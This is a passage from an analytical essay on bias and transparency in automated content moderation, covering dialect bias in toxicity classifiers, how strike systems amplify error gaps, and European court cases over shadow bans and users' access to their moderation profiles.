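The best-known evidence concerns African American English (AAE), a dialect used by many Black Americans, though not all, and by some other people. In 2019, Perspective, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores comments for toxicity, gave "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%, although AAE speakers understand the second sentence as harmless.

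Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, looked for the source of such errors in two collections of labelled tweets, the Davidson dataset of 24,783 and a set of about 100,000 by Antigoni-Maria Founta and colleagues. They estimated each tweet's dialect with a model that had learned from census data which words people use in Black and white neighbourhoods. Tweets that resembled AAE were more likely to be labelled "offensive" or "abusive". They then trained a classifier on each dataset and measured how often it applied one of these labels when the human labellers had not.

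| Training data | Label | Wrongly applied to AAE tweets | Wrongly applied to white-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Founta | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |

Some of these tweets were hate speech that the classifier put in the wrong category, so not every error affected a harmless tweet. But the table may understate the problem, because the test labels were the same kind as the training labels. If a labeller wrongly marked a friendly AAE tweet as offensive and the classifier gave it the same label, the result was scored as correct.

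On the Davidson dataset, the classifier was more accurate on AAE tweets (94.3%) than on white-aligned ones (87.5%), probably because the labellers had marked most AAE tweets as offensive and the classifier did the same. Anyone who compared only accuracy would have wrongly concluded that the system worked better for AAE speakers.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained simple word-based classifiers on five datasets, including the two above, Waseem and Hovy's tweets, and a harassment dataset by Jennifer Golbeck and colleagues. They ran each classifier on tweets by people who wrote mostly in AAE and by people who wrote mostly in white-aligned English. The table shows how often the classifiers applied some of the labels.

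| Training data | Label | AAE users' tweets | White-aligned users' tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Hate | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Davidson | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| Founta | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| Golbeck | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |

Nobody had checked which of these tweets were abusive, so the differences could partly reflect how often each group posted abuse. To test this, the researchers compared only tweets that contained the same swear word or slur. Most of the gaps narrowed, and a few reversed, but many persisted. Among tweets containing the b-word, for example, the classifier trained on Founta's data labelled 7.4% of AAE users' tweets as hate, against 2.7% of the other users' tweets.

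Feminist and anti-racism activists had labelled one of the five datasets, but the classifier trained on it still classified tweets by users of African American English as sexist almost twice as often. So using expert labellers doesn't necessarily remove the bias.

Giving labellers information about the author helped more. Sap and colleagues asked workers to rate 1,351 tweets. Without information about the author, the workers said 42.5% of the AAE tweets could offend someone. The figure fell to 33.1% when the researchers told workers the tweet's likely dialect, and to 30.1% when they asked workers to consider the author's likely race. Three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Still, the experiment supports the argument that people judge a post better when they know something about its author.

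### What newer systems get wrong

Platforms are replacing tools like Perspective, which Google has deprecated, with language models that read a written policy and apply it. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight such systems on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. Members of the groups that had reclaimed the slurs had judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory. No system's agreement with those judgments exceeded a Cohen's kappa of 0.30 across the three slurs, where 0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On the n-word, nearly every system scored below zero. WildGuard, a model designed to check requests to chatbots, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

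Part of this failure comes from the labels. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), who built the collection, found in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* that members of the same community often disagreed with each other. On a scale where 0 again means chance, their agreement was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.15 for the f-word and only 0.06 for the n-word. No system could agree closely with the majority of a group so divided. The labellers also assumed that the author belonged to the group, while the systems had no information about the author.

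Language models do better when they have information about the author's demographics. In *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations*, models judged simulated posts that varied in their use of slurs and in the user's demographics. The larger models' decisions were close to those of 1,854 human participants, but demographic and lexical biases remained. *Auditing multimodal large language models for context-aware content moderation* reports that GPT-4o recognised the norms that let marginalised groups use reclaimed slurs. To get this benefit, a service would have to tell the model each author's race or sexual orientation.

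Other tests concern what a post is about. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial moderation services in 2024. On one set of 400 texts about Jewish people, half of them harmless, Google's service flagged 385. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a test on machine-written texts, Perspective correctly flagged 87 texts about gay people and wrongly flagged 508, so 15% of its flags were right. These errors affect some authors more than others because people often write about their own lives. For example, in *Safety-Flag* (2026), two of three small language models flagged a harmless message about coming out to one's parents.

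More capable models reduce the problem in some languages but not in others. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested five open systems in eleven languages. Two of the three work for a company that makes safety tools. They used hateful statements without slurs or insults, and harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as replies that quote it. In nine languages, larger models were much better than a small one at telling the two apart. In Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters, they barely improved. One of the larger models wrongly flagged 29% of the harmless Arabic sentences, about the same share as in English, but missed 63% of the hateful Arabic sentences, compared with 9% of the English ones. Error rates on ordinary posts would be lower, since the researchers chose sentences that are easy to confuse.

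### How three strikes enlarge a small error

A single false flag removes one post. When the service also records each flag as a strike against the account, small differences in error rates between groups can become large differences in how often their members are suspended.

Suppose a social network has two groups of users who break the rules equally often. The harmless users in both groups each post 200 times a year, and the network's classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of their posts in the first group and 1% in the second. Anyone with three strikes loses their account.

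On average, a harmless user in the first group collects one false strike, and one in the second group collects two. The chance of getting exactly *k* strikes is

P(k) = C(200, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

where p is the chance that the classifier wrongly flags a post, and C(200, k) is the number of ways to choose k posts out of 200.

| False strikes in a year | First group (0.5% of posts) | Second group (1% of posts) |
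|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 13% |
| 1 | 37% | 27% |
| 2 | 18% | 27% |
| 3 or more (suspended) | 8% | 32% |

The classifier is twice as likely to make a mistake about the second group's posts, but the network is four times as likely to suspend that group's harmless users. The gap grows because the network suspends a harmless user only after three mistakes. If mistakes were very rare, doubling the chance of each one would multiply the chance of three by almost eight (2 × 2 × 2).

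The calculation treats each flag as independent. But the classifier may repeatedly flag a user's favourite phrase, so some users would collect strikes much faster than others in their group.

The profile's errors can then affect later moderation. If the groups are the same size, four fifths of the wrongly suspended users belong to the second. A new classifier trained on suspended accounts would learn to treat the second group's vocabulary and contacts as signs of abuse. A network that checked users with strikes more strictly would also flag more of the second group's posts, including harmless ones.

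### Instagram's test in 2019

The closest public evidence about a real account-removal system comes from Instagram. In mid-2019, employees of its owner, Facebook (now Meta), tested proposed rules for disabling accounts automatically. Under these rules, users whose activity suggested they were Black were about 50% more likely to lose their accounts than those whose activity suggested they were white. According to The Hill's *Facebook researchers say findings on racial bias were ignored by superiors*, two current employees and one former employee told NBC News about the finding and said managers had told them to stop the research and not to share it with colleagues.

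Reports differ on what happened next. The Hill reports that Instagram introduced the system despite the finding. Gizmodo's *Facebook Researchers Say Higher-Ups Ignored Their Findings on Instagram's Racist Algorithm* reports that Instagram never used the proposed rules but deployed a revised version, which employees said they were barred from testing for racial bias. The Daily Beast's *FB Execs Ignored Research Showing Instagram's Algorithm Banned Black Users* gives the same account.

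Facebook said it had halted the work because the researchers' method was flawed. Alex Schultz, a vice president, denied that the company had ignored research and said it had set standards to make work on bias rigorous and ethical.

The 50% figure calls for caution. The published reports don't say how accurately the researchers inferred race from activity, or how many of the disabled accounts had broken the rules. But flaws in the test were a reason to run a better one, and by barring tests of the revised system, Facebook lost the chance to find out whether it had fixed the problem.

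A gap of this size could come from a very small difference in error rates. In the three-strikes example, wrongly flagging 0.6% of one group's posts instead of 0.5% would raise the share of that group's harmless users who are suspended from 8% to 12%, a 50% increase. Nobody has published enough about Instagram's rules to show whether this happened there.

Meta had begun studying whether its platforms treat users differently by race, NPR Illinois reported in November 2021 (*Facebook will examine whether it treats Black users differently*).

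### Who reports losing posts, and who reports whom

In surveys of social media users reported in *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (Haimson, Delmonaco et al., 2021), political conservatives, transgender people and Black people said they had lost more posts and accounts than others, but for different reasons. Conservatives had often posted things that broke the rules, such as misinformation, while transgender and Black participants had often lost posts about their identity that followed the rules or fell into grey areas. Mayworm et al. (2023), citing earlier research, give the examples of trans users' posts about healthcare and Black users' posts about racial justice.

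The survey relies on people's memories and descriptions, but it shows why removal rates alone can't prove bias. A service can remove the same number of posts from two groups while enforcing its rules against one and misreading the other.

Users can create a gap between groups by reporting one group's posts more often, even when the service has the same error rate for every group. Suppose moderators check only posts that users report, and wrongly remove 2% of the harmless posts they check. Most people have five of their 200 posts reported in a year. Thirty people in a group chat decide to drive Maya, a trans woman, off the network, and report 100 of her posts. Under the three-strikes rule, she has about a 32% chance of being suspended, compared with less than 0.01% for a typical user.

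The moderators are no harsher on Maya's posts than on anyone else's, but they review twenty times as many of hers. If the network also counts reports directly in its risk score, the campaign can raise her score even when moderators reject every report. Reports from other users are among the signals that improved Cheng and colleagues' predictions, so services have a reason to count them.

A service can weaken such campaigns by counting only reports that moderators uphold and treating a burst of reports from connected accounts as one. It can also give less weight to people whose reports are usually wrong, although this means profiling the people who report. None of these measures prevents the extra mistakes that come from checking more of Maya's posts, so the service might also judge her strikes in proportion to the number of her posts it has checked.

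### Changing the training, the threshold or the strikes

The most direct remedy is to reduce bias in the classifier. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, used adversarial training. One part of the program learns to predict a tweet's dialect from the numbers the classifier computes, while the classifier learns to make those predictions fail. They report far fewer false positives on African American English text with little loss of accuracy. The method needs dialect estimates only for the training tweets, not for the finished classifier's users.

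A service could also keep the classifier and set a different threshold for each group. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) found that toxic-bert, an older toxicity model, scored AAE text 1.8 times as high on average as standard American English, so a single threshold removes more AAE posts. In the strikes example, a higher threshold for the second group could lower its false-flag rate to 0.5% and make the suspension rates equal.

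But a higher threshold misses more abuse, and much of the abuse written in a dialect may be aimed at people who speak it. Sabadin and colleagues warn that making a system less sensitive to a dialect also reduces its speakers' protection. Chance and Chang saw a similar effect when they told ShieldGemma, a moderation model, that reclaimed language was not a violation. Its scores fell by 0.13 on average for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory uses.

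Group thresholds also require the service to assign every user to a group. Under the ICO's test, treating people differently because of an inferred race counts as processing special category data. A threshold based on the dialect of each post would avoid a permanent racial label on the account, though dialect is a proxy for race.

A third option is to change what the service does with strikes. The table applies four rules to the same two groups.

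| Rule | First group suspended | Second group suspended | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One strike | 63% | 87% | 1.4 |
| Three strikes | 8% | 32% | 4 |
| Three strikes, with the count restarting every 50 posts | 0.8% | 5.4% | 7 |
| Five strikes | 0.4% | 5.2% | 15 |

Letting strikes expire reduces wrongful suspensions in both groups, from 32% to about 5% in the second. The ratio between the groups gets worse, however, because the first group's rate falls by an even larger proportion. A service that judged fairness by the ratio alone would choose the one-strike rule, which suspends most of the harmless users in both groups. The difference in percentage points is a better guide, and it falls from 24 to about 5.

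Letting strikes expire also helps abusive users. If the network caught someone twice in every 50 posts, that person would never lose their account. A service could limit this problem by letting minor strikes expire quickly and keeping those for serious abuse, such as threats, for longer.

### Why a fairness audit needs trait data

A service can't know whether any of these remedies works without a fairness audit, which compares how its system treats different groups. The basic audit takes harmless posts or users from each group and compares what share the system wrongly flags. The audit should also compare missed abuse, since a system can cut false positives by flagging less abuse.

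Auditors need to know which group each user belongs to. If Dana's forum has deleted everyone's gender to protect privacy, it can't check whether its spam score blocks more women than men. Any disparity would remain, because the forum still has proxies for gender, such as contacts and vocabulary.

Audits also need enough cases. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, an audit needs about 4,700 harmless posts per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false-positive rates of 0.5% and 1%, and about 86,000 to detect one between 0.5% and 0.6%. Small samples can also show gaps where none exist. Sabadin and colleagues simulated ten language groups with the same 10% error rate and 100 cases each. The measured error rates of the best and worst groups differed by 9.2 percentage points on average, by chance alone.

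Several methods avoid collecting traits, but each measures something narrower:

- Hartmann and colleagues swapped the name of one group for another in otherwise identical sentences and compared the scores. This tests how a classifier reads text, but not what a profile does with contacts or reports.
- *FairMon* (2026) describes a tool that compares moderation decisions across languages, using the explanations that platforms file under the Digital Services Act. It can show that a platform automates more decisions in one language, but not that more of them are wrong.
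- *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026) also compares languages, and checks several stages of a moderation system to find where a gap begins. It makes no claim about demographic groups.
- *Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness* (2024) found that how unequally Twitter distributed engagement among all users was closely related to disparities between groups, with correlations of up to 0.78. Suspensions may not follow the same pattern.

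An audit needs trait labels for only a sample of users, while group thresholds need one for every user. At 200 posts each, 430 people would supply the 86,000 posts, although auditors would want more people because one person's posts resemble one another. Sap and colleagues used a similar sample of tweets from 4,132 survey participants who had stated their race, 374 of them African American. A service could ask volunteers for the same information, use it only for audits and keep it out of the moderation system.

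However, volunteers may not be typical users. People who distrust a platform are less likely to tell it their race or sexual orientation, and a survey of current users would miss those it has already suspended. The platform would need to invite users before it knew whom it would suspend, then follow what happened to them.

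## Can users see how they have been profiled, and should they?

A fairness audit can reveal that a service wrongly suspends too many people from one group, but those people still won't know what happened in their own cases. Mishra and colleagues asked whether users can find out how a service has profiled them, and whether they can find out how it has profiled others. A good system would let users see how they have been profiled but not how others have been.

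Suppose Dana's forum deletes posts by users with high risk scores after a single report, but has a moderator check reports about everyone else. Victor, who manages a rival team, reports three of her harmless posts, and all three vanish within seconds. When he reports other people's posts, nothing happens. The danger of observability is that Victor can now tell that Dana's score is high without ever seeing it, and can silence her by reporting her posts. The forum could avoid this by having moderators check every report, whatever the author's score.

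None of this is a reason to hide the score from Dana. If the forum tells her privately, Victor learns nothing, and she can ask the forum to correct the mistake. The argument for keeping profiles secret from the users they describe is different. Some of those users are scammers or groomers who would use the information to avoid detection. Courts in Amsterdam and Ghent have weighed such secrecy against users' rights in lawsuits over shadow bans.

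### The account that vanished from search

On 11 October 2023 Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal scholar and privacy activist with about 20,000 followers on X, posted about an EU plan to combat child sexual abuse. He quoted a critic who objected that companies would scan the chats of hundreds of millions of people to catch relatively few criminals, and linked to a news report whose headline contained the Dutch word for child pornography. X's automatic detection system flagged the post and restricted his whole account. According to Court of Amsterdam (2024), X stopped suggesting his name when people typed it, removed his posts from search results, and stopped showing them in the timelines of people who didn't follow him.

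The restriction began with a flag on one post, not with a judgement about Mekić's past conduct or contacts. Information about him might have helped prevent it. X later wrote that its system had safeguards meant to spare journalists and researchers, but they didn't work in his case.

X did not tell him about the restriction. He learned of it from other users who had been unable to find him. On 13 October he asked X for his data, and two days later he added questions about automated decisions. X lifted the restriction on 16 October after a further review found it unjustified, again without telling him. A month after his request, X referred him to its privacy policy. X's lawyer did not identify the post that had caused the restriction until January 2024.

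By then Mekić had brought two cases, one under the GDPR and one under the Digital Services Act, and was representing himself in both. The Amsterdam district court decided the GDPR case on 4 July (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2024). Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to a copy of the personal data that an organisation holds about them, including opinions and assessments. The court found that general information about what X might do with people's data did not let Mekić check what it had done with his. X also pointed to an archive that users can download, but the court said this seemed to record mostly what a user had done, such as posting or blocking, and not what X had done with the information.

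X denied using reputation scores or labels, but Mekić produced images that showed labels on accounts, and the court didn't believe the denial. It ordered X to disclose his scores and labels, along with his entries in Guano, an internal system that lists every action X has taken on an account in date order. X also had to explain the automated decision to restrict him, including the factors used to make it. The court gave X a month to comply and set a penalty of €4,000 for each day after that.

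X had argued that the decision was not automated, because people had chosen the system's settings. The court rejected this argument because no person had taken part in the decision to restrict the account.

Mekić also asked whether he was on a "blacklist". X denied keeping one, and the court refused to order disclosure because he had not shown that he was on one. For similar reasons, it rejected his request for any report X had sent about him to NCMEC, the American centre that collects reports of child exploitation. Users may therefore need evidence that a hidden record exists before they can see it. Mekić had images of the labels, but most users would have nothing comparable.

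The judgment under the Digital Services Act came a day later. X had argued that the Act's duty to explain restrictions covered only specific posts, not restrictions on a whole account. The judge replied that hiding an account also hides its posts. The court found that X had breached that duty and its contract with Mekić, who paid for a premium subscription, and awarded him the $1.87 he had asked for. *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA* (Golunova, 2024) reports that the judge refused to order X to explain the restriction because X had by then given Mekić the information.

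### What X could black out

According to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch court emphasises need for transparency in digital moderation decisions*, X offered Mekić some of his data in August 2024 if he signed a non-disclosure agreement, but he refused. X then asked the court to cancel or reduce the daily penalties, arguing that it had done all it could. The court rejected the request in March 2025 because X could have obeyed the order but had chosen to provide only limited information.

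When X did release the Guano notes, it blacked out large parts of them to protect trade secrets. According to MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026), Mekić had received about 10% of his data. X appealed against the original order. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal read the unredacted notes, then considered each kind of information separately. The table shows what it decided on 14 April 2026, as described in ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026).

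| Information in the notes | Could X withhold it? | The court's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Content labels, such as "not suitable for work" | No | X could not explain how showing them to this user would help anyone get around its systems |
| Labels from the advertising system | No | They gave only a level of reliability and did not reveal how the system worked |
| Spam filter labels | No | There were few of them, some were out of date, and X had not shown a concrete risk |
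| Account security data | No | Mekić already knew most of what they contained |
| Technical data | No | X gave only general reasons for secrecy |
| Names of staff | Yes | They are other people's personal data, and Mekić did not want them |
| Exact times of automated actions | Yes, but X had to give the date | They show how fast X's systems react, which people who run bots could exploit |

X lost wherever it relied on a general fear of misuse, but won on the exact times because it could explain how someone would misuse them. For example, a bot operator who knows that the system takes four minutes to react can send as many messages as possible in the first three.

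The list also shows how much X had recorded about a user it had restricted over one post. X's systems had labelled his content, his suitability for advertisers and his resemblance to a spammer. A service that judges a post by its text may still hold a profile of the author.

The judgment took effect immediately, but its influence on other cases is uncertain. In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak*, the Dutch state secretary for justice, Claudia van Bruggen (2026), told parliament that the court had applied Article 15 to the particular facts of the case, not reinterpreted it. She agreed that companies can refuse access only in exceptional circumstances, but did not say which other companies the judgment would affect.

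X hid Mekić's account for about five days. Mekić, a legal scholar whose doctoral research is on automated decisions, took two and a half years to obtain a judgment on what X had recorded about him. Few people could do the same, so a right of access that depends on lawsuits will mostly benefit experts.

### A shadow ban based on strikes

On 3 June 2024, a month before the Amsterdam rulings, the Ghent Court of Appeal in Belgium decided a case that did depend on a user's record. In early 2021, Meta had cut the reach of the Facebook page of Tom Vandendriessche, a Belgian politician who is now a member of the European Parliament. Meta told the court that it had considered his history of violations and the number and seriousness of the strikes against the page (Stolle, 2024, *Belgian case regarding payment of damages for shadowbanning a politician by META*).

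Meta could show human involvement in only one sanction. The court found that the shadow ban significantly affected Vandendriessche, because a politician depends on reaching people, and that he had no way to contest it. Both findings mattered under the GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions. Meta had also failed to explain the logic of the system. Its privacy policy mentioned "automated processing", which the court considered too vague to tell users that a program might decide their case.

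Meta told users when they broke a rule, but not what each violation would lead to. Someone could know about every strike on their record without knowing that the strikes had led to a shadow ban. The court also noted that Meta had not restricted his paid advertising. Since he was buying advertisements to reach his own followers, this gave the impression that Meta imposed only penalties that cost it nothing.

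Unlike Mekić, Vandendriessche had broken the service's rules. The court found that Meta had correctly applied its standards to several of the posts it removed, including pictures of blackface, and had wrongly removed only one, about a terrorist attack. It still held all the removals unlawful because Meta had not properly informed users about its automated decisions. So a user who has broken the rules is also entitled to know how a service decides on the penalty. *The DSA's first shadow banning case* (Leerssen, 2024) gives the damages as €27,279.03.

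Vandendriessche lost on one point. Meta said it had lifted the shadow ban at the end of 2021, but he produced figures showing that his posts still reached far fewer people than in 2020. Meta replied that reach depends on many things, including how often a person posts and how followers respond, and that it had reduced the spread of social content across the platform that year. The court accepted this. Shadow bans are hard to prove because a user who sees only the number of viewers can't distinguish a penalty from a change to the algorithm that ranks posts.

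Mekić's restriction was easier to prove because anyone could search for his name and see that he was missing. Leerssen points out that other restrictions, such as ranking a post lower in people's feeds, are subtler by design. But a restriction that is easy to prove is also easy for strangers to notice.

| | Other people can notice | Other people can't notice |
|---|---|---|
| The user knows | Meta's warnings on Vandendriessche's page | A private notice |
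| The user doesn't know | Mekić's absence from search results | The cut in Vandendriessche's reach |

The court found that the warnings probably damaged Vandendriessche's reputation. Mekić was in the worst position, because strangers knew about his restriction before he did. Neither company sent a private notice, which would have let the user object without anyone else being told.

### What services must tell users

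The Digital Services Act requires something close to a private notice. Under Article 17, a service that removes a post, reduces its visibility or suspends an account because of illegal content or a breach of its terms must send the user a statement of reasons. This must cover:

- what the restriction is and how long it will last
- the facts behind it, including whether someone's report prompted it
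- whether the service used automated means
- the law or rule that the content broke, and why
- how the user can appeal

The statement must be specific enough for the user to appeal effectively. None of X's messages to Mekić met this standard. One was an automatic reply saying that a specialist would look at his request. Another described what X's systems "may" do to posts. The lawyer's letter in January named the post but did not describe the extent of the restriction or explain how to challenge it.

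Information about reports could matter a great deal to someone like Maya, the target of a hostile mass-reporting campaign in an earlier example. If the statements she receives repeatedly mention user reports, she can tell the network that she may be the target of a campaign. The service should name the reporter only where strictly necessary, to protect people who report real abuse.

Article 17 still leaves gaps in what users learn about their profiles. It applies when a service acts because of content a user provided, so Dana's forum could argue that it restricted her because of how many strangers she contacted and how they responded, not because of anything she wrote. The forum also doesn't have to send a statement about a score it stores but doesn't act on, so Dana would never have heard about her score if it had been 0.6 instead of 0.8.

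The GDPR partly fills these gaps by letting people request their data at any time without giving a reason. Dana could request her score even if the forum had never used it. But she would have to suspect that it existed, so the right is much more useful if the forum has told its users that it profiles them.

The UK GDPR requires this too. Services must tell users that they process personal data in profiling tools, why, on what legal basis, how long they keep the data and with whom they share it. The ICO gives the example of a gaming service that bans accounts its tool identifies as bots, without mentioning the tool to its users. This is unlikely to be lawful, and the service could improve its position by updating its privacy policy. The ICO treats the required disclosures as a minimum. Because profiling tools are often highly intrusive, it asks services to consider telling users more, for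 instance by notifying them of any action based on a profile and explaining the reason.

A further right applies when a program alone makes a decision with serious effects. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice set out what the person can demand, in a case about automated credit assessment involving the company Dun & Bradstreet. *Het inzagerecht ex art. 15 AVG en het beroep op gerechtvaardigde belangen* (Irion, Leerssen and Metikoš, 2025) summarises the ruling. The company must explain how its system works and how it reached the result in that person's case. The explanation must be understandable to a non-expert and good enough for the person to contest the decision. A general description of the algorithm is not enough, but the company does not have to hand over the mathematical formula.

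A sufficient explanation for Dana might read: "We stopped you from messaging strangers because 28 of the 40 people you wrote to in your first week did not reply, nine blocked you, and two of your three new contacts have been banned for fraud." She could answer that she was recruiting for a football team and did not know about the bans. If the forum sent her only the formula that combines these facts into a score of 0.8, she would have no specific claim to dispute.

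If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to give the information to a court or regulator, which then weighs the interests of both sides. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal followed this approach when it read the unredacted notes. The court or regulator can then test the secrecy claim, but only after the user has complained or gone to court.

### The case for keeping profiles secret

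An innocent user and a scammer would receive the same explanation. If Dana is told that unanswered messages raised her score, the ticket sellers can learn this too and have accomplices reply to their messages. If the online game published its grooming rule, an adult could avoid detection by writing to 29 unknown children a week instead of 30.

Shadow bans can also depend on secrecy. Trolls who don't know that nobody sees their posts may keep posting from the same account instead of opening a new one, which can take only minutes. Techdirt's *DSA Ruling* (2024), a commentary on the July judgment, objected that a service that must announce a shadow ban is in effect inviting the troll to "come yell at me". On this view, the judgment effectively outlaws a useful tool.

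Explanations also make it easier to find a system's limits by trial and error. Suppose the forum restricts anyone who messages more than a certain number of strangers in a week, and the secret limit is between 1 and 1,024. A scammer messages 512 strangers from one account. If the forum restricts that account, the next one tries 256, and if not, 768. Each attempt halves the range, so ten accounts are enough to find the exact limit. This works only if the scammer knows that the forum is counting strangers. Without an explanation, the scammer would also have to test the wording of the messages, the age of the account and its contacts. If the forum hides the restriction as well, each attempt becomes harder to interpret.

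The ICO advises services to weigh any openness beyond the legal minimum against the risk that malicious users will evade their tools. In one of its examples, a social media company that looks for scammers tells users what kinds of decisions it makes with its tool and what type of automated technology the tool uses, but not which signals the tool looks for.

The Digital Services Act gives services less room to withhold explanations. Leerssen notes that Article 17 exempts misleading high-volume commercial content and some orders from authorities, but has no general exception for cases where an explanation would help people evade moderation. X told the Amsterdam judge that sending these explanations would be disproportionate, given the number of posts on the platform. The judge replied that the Act expects more of large platforms. Leerssen agrees that explanations could in theory help criminals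 and spammers, but considers the worry premature while platforms so often fail to explain anything.

That answers the complaint about burden better than it answers Techdirt's objection. A persistent troll who is not selling anything falls outside the exception for commercial spam, so the service has to notify him. This will help him and leave the people he harasses worse off. The law in effect accepts this so that people like Mekić can find out about mistakes.

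### What a user's own log gives away

Before the appeal judgment, Irion and colleagues wrote an unpaid expert opinion arguing that Mekić should receive his Guano notes in full, though they had not seen the notes themselves. They argued mainly that the notes record results, such as what kind of flag an account received and what X did about it, and not the rules or algorithms that produced the flag. Someone who reads that X flagged a post for possible child exploitation does not learn how the system reached that conclusion.

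X argued at a hearing in September 2025 that people could work out the rules by comparing their logs with their posts. The scholars doubted this would help abusers much. Abusers would learn from Mekić's log that X watches for the word "kinderporno", which anyone could guess. Modern systems combine several methods, and companies keep changing them, so data a few months old may be useless. Abusers can also learn a good deal without any log by checking whether a post has vanished. People who request their data may also have to prove who they are, which those with fake accounts usually want to avoid.

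Their argument is stronger for Mekić than for users in general. The halving method described above needs only a few accounts, and a recent log would make it easier to use. Identity checks would deter some scammers, but a gang could recruit people to open accounts in their own names. The scholars accept that a service can sometimes refuse part of a request, for example if the log concerns a suspected crime or repeated violations.

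They also counted X's moderation actions in the Netherlands between October 2024 and March 2025. X took 1,506 actions for suspected breaches of the law and 4,532,028 under its own rules. They used these figures to show that X rarely enforces criminal law and so can't often justify secrecy as a way to prevent crime. But 97% of the actions under X's rules (4,415,694) concerned spam and platform manipulation, where people have the strongest motive to study a system and get around it.

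Excluding spam and manipulation cases, the same figures include about 116,000 actions over six months, or roughly 640 a day for the whole of the Netherlands. As a compromise, X could explain those actions to users in detail and still tell suspected spammers less. However, the exception in Article 17 may not cover the whole spam category, because some manipulation is political, not commercial.

The Court of Appeal, which had seen the notes, mostly reached the same conclusion as the scholars, but not on the exact times of automated actions. The scholars had argued that dates and times were not trade secrets and that X had no good reason to withhold anything. After reading the notes, the court accepted that the times could help bots, a risk the scholars had missed by arguing about logs in general. To limit that risk, it removed only the hours and minutes.

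Explaining a decision is riskier than disclosing a log. The scholars acknowledge that the danger of evasion grows as people ask for more detail about how a company reached a decision, and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling requires companies to give some of that detail. How much harm disclosure does depends on the signal. If the forum tells scammers it looks for the phrase "cheap tickets", they will write "affordable seats". If it tells them it counts how many people block them, they have to get fewer people to block them, which is harder, though accomplices could still dilute the figures by replying.

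Irion and colleagues connect this to Article 25 of the GDPR, which requires organisations to design their systems so that people can exercise their rights. They argue that X should build moderation tools that still work after some of their settings become known. Otherwise companies would have a reason to build systems that are easy to trick, because they could then refuse every request on security grounds.

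The table applies this reasoning to Dana's forum by comparing what she would gain from each piece of information with what a scammer would gain.

| Information | Use to Dana | Use to a scammer |
|---|---|---|
| The restriction, its length and how to appeal | She learns why nobody is answering and can object | Small, since a second account would reveal the restriction anyway |
| The kinds of signal that counted against her | She can explain that she was recruiting players | Larger, because it shows which behaviour to change |
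| Her score and the forum's threshold | She can see how close the decision was | Larger, because it allows precise testing |
| The names of the people who blocked her | Very little | A list of people to retaliate against |

The forum should always give Dana the information in the first row. It has a fairly good case for withholding the threshold, and a very good one for withholding the names, since releasing them would also expose other people's decisions. The second row is harder. Dana can't defend herself without that information, and most people such a tool flags may be harmless, as with the game's grooming rule. A service could have a moderator review each case before restricting anyone, so that it sends explanations mainly to people it still suspects.

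Suspected grooming may also justify delaying notice, because a notice could prompt an adult to delete messages or to persuade a child to move to another app. This is a reason to wait until the service has secured the evidence and protected the child, but not to hide a harmless coach's profile forever.

### Instagram's Account Status

Some platforms now show users part of this information without being asked. In 2023 Instagram updated its Account Status tool, which tells people whether their profile or posts break its recommendation guidelines. Instagram does not recommend such content to people who don't follow the author.

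LSE's *Instagram's Account Status tools criticised as opaque, ineffective and discriminatory by creators* (2026) reports a survey of 100 pole dancers who post on Instagram, conducted by LSE researcher Carolina Are. Pole dancers had reason to be wary of the tools because in 2019 Instagram had apologised for hiding posts under the hashtags they used most, which it called an error. In the survey, 65% said that notices about violations had not improved their experience, and 72% said the same about the chance to appeal.

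Users complained that the tool told them Instagram would not recommend a post but not why, or how to avoid the problem next time. They had to find the notices themselves. Some won an appeal and then saw Instagram flag the same content again, and others never heard the result. This is what Are calls "performative transparency", where the company appears open without giving people anything they can use.

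Meta left Vandendriessche unaware that his strikes would reduce his reach, though he knew which rules he had broken. The dancers knew that Instagram had limited their reach but not what they had done to cause it. A useful notice must identify the post, the rule it broke and the resulting penalty. It can do this without revealing how the system detected the post, so the concern that notices help people evade detection does not justify omitting these details.

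The survey does not show how Instagram users in general feel about the tool, because pole dancers are more likely than most people to run into rules about nudity. It also did not compare them with similar users who lacked the tool. Some of their frustration may be with the rules themselves, which no explanation would resolve.

It also doesn't show whether notices make people less likely to break the rules again. Many of the dancers said they had started censoring themselves to avoid penalties. Instagram would record this as fewer violations, even though the rules may have allowed some of the posts they held back. To find out whether an explanation works, a platform would have to check whether people stop posting forbidden content and keep posting allowed content.

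## What may be done to a user because of a profile?

A service can use a profile only to work out what a joke means, or it can limit a user's reach, as Instagram did to the pole dancers, or close an account that its owner has used for ten years. The last of Mishra and colleagues' four questions is whether a service profiles people to act against them or for something more benign. Many uses fall between those two, and the same profile can serve all of them.

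### From reading a post to closing an account

The table lists six uses of a profile, roughly in order of how much a harmless user loses if the profile is wrong. For each use, it gives a hypothetical example of Dana's forum acting on a wrong profile.

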